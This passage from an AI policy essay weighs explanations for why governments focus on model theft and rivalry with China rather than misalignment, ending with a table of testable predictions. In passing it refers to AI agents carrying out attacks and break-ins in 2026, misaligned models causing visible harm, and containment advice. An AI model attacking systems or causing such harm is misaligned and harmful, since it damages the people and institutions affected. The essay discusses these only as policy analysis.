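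Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably solve misalignment, but that they would need time during the most dangerous period. A country could spend six months on safety if it had a lead of a year or two, but not if its lead was only two months. He argued that stopping theft protects the time needed for alignment. Several supporters of the 2026 distillation bills made the same argument.

Critics reply that this argument helps to create the race it describes. If American officials start a crash programme because they expect China to race, Chinese officials will have a reason to start their own. Each side can then point to the other as proof that it was right, and neither can easily give up some of its lead to work on safety. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears, who found that past attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity mostly failed when great powers put national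 security and their own rivalry first.

The criticism has some merit as a warning about the future, but it can't explain the whole rivalry. American intelligence ranked China among the top espionage threats in 2015, nine years before Aschenbrenner's essay. Protecting model weights also doesn't require announcing a race or threatening rivals.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raised broader doubts in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025. He used "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to security institutions. He saw little sign of this shift, though many people treated it as inevitable. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small, and private investors were paying for rapid progress without government direction. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for private investment in computing for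 OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses.

Leicht suggested that some of those who predicted securitisation stood to gain from it. Established developers could build relationships with the government that new competitors could not match, and defence companies could win contracts. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who disliked regulating AI as a commercial product would support making it more reliable as a strategic weapon. Leicht did not show that these incentives actually motivated anyone, and he allowed that many people were sincerely worried.

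He also thought the safety advocates might regret the bargain. Once officials classify what a model can do, outside experts can no longer check the officials' claims. The secrecy around the NSA's 2026 testing framework is an example. Agencies also rarely give up budgets or secrets once they have them, and a military race could encourage more corner-cutting than a commercial one.

Security institutions have a much larger role in AI now than when Leicht was writing, but that does not settle the dispute. The people who predicted this may have been right about the technology, or officials may have acted because so many people had told them it was inevitable. Either way, the China argument is persuasive partly because the government already has offices, laws and habits for dealing with a foreign adversary, so legibility is part of this explanation too.

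### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of what happened in 2026 fits more than one of these explanations. They differ more clearly in what they imply would change the imbalance.

Visible harm is the easiest condition to check, because the break-ins of 2026 were a small example of it. In July Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that "some scary thing" might suddenly create interest in strengthening CAISI. Jones and Baumgartner's theory allows for such jumps. By November presidents and prime ministers were discussing the agents' attacks, but CAISI still had no permanent leader. The attacks may have been too small to cause a jump, or five months may have been too short a time.

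No one has yet developed a cheap and reliable way to detect a model's real goals, but such a method would allow a better test of these explanations. If tractability explains the imbalance, money and rules should soon follow the method's development. If commercial interest explains it, the method should meet resistance if using it delays releases.

Industry's position has changed only partly. Six companies accepted outside evaluation in the September accord, but the accord is voluntary. If the leading developers jointly asked Congress for binding limits on their own models and Congress still did nothing, commercial interest would look much less important as an explanation for the imbalance.

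The table lists each explanation's predictions, and its last column gives those that anyone can already check against the record up to early December 2026.

| Explanation | If a misaligned model causes visible harm | If a remedy appears | If industry changes its position | Checkable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility gap | Agencies deal with the hacking or the late notice and leave the cause to the developer | Agencies act once they can audit it | Little changes until Congress names an office | Harm: yes, and it fits |
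| Crowding out | Attention to theft falls as attention to misalignment rises | Little changes while China dominates the agenda | Little changes while China dominates the agenda | Harm: yes, and it fits poorly, since both subjects drew new bills |
| Commercial interest | Companies make voluntary promises and binding rules stall | Developers adopt it if it is cheap and resist it if it delays releases | Binding rules pass soon after leading developers support them | Harm: yes, and it fits so far. Industry: not yet |
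| Tractability | Agencies pay for containment and do little about alignment | Money and rules follow quickly | Little changes, because nobody knows what to require | Harm: partly, since CISA's advice was about containment. Remedy: not yet |
| Accepted risk | Deployment continues unless the harm seems worse than delay | Officials adopt it if it does not slow deployment | Officials buy from whoever delivers fastest | Harm: not fairly, because the damage was small |
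| Party politics | The parties divide over the response | Support depends on which party adopts it first | Support depends on which companies ask | Harm: yes, and it fits poorly, since most bills had sponsors from both parties |
| China frame | Advocates use the harm to argue for measures against China | Advocates present it as an American advantage | Support for measures against theft weakens if developers stop talking about China | Harm: partly, since some supporters of H.R. 8283 did this |
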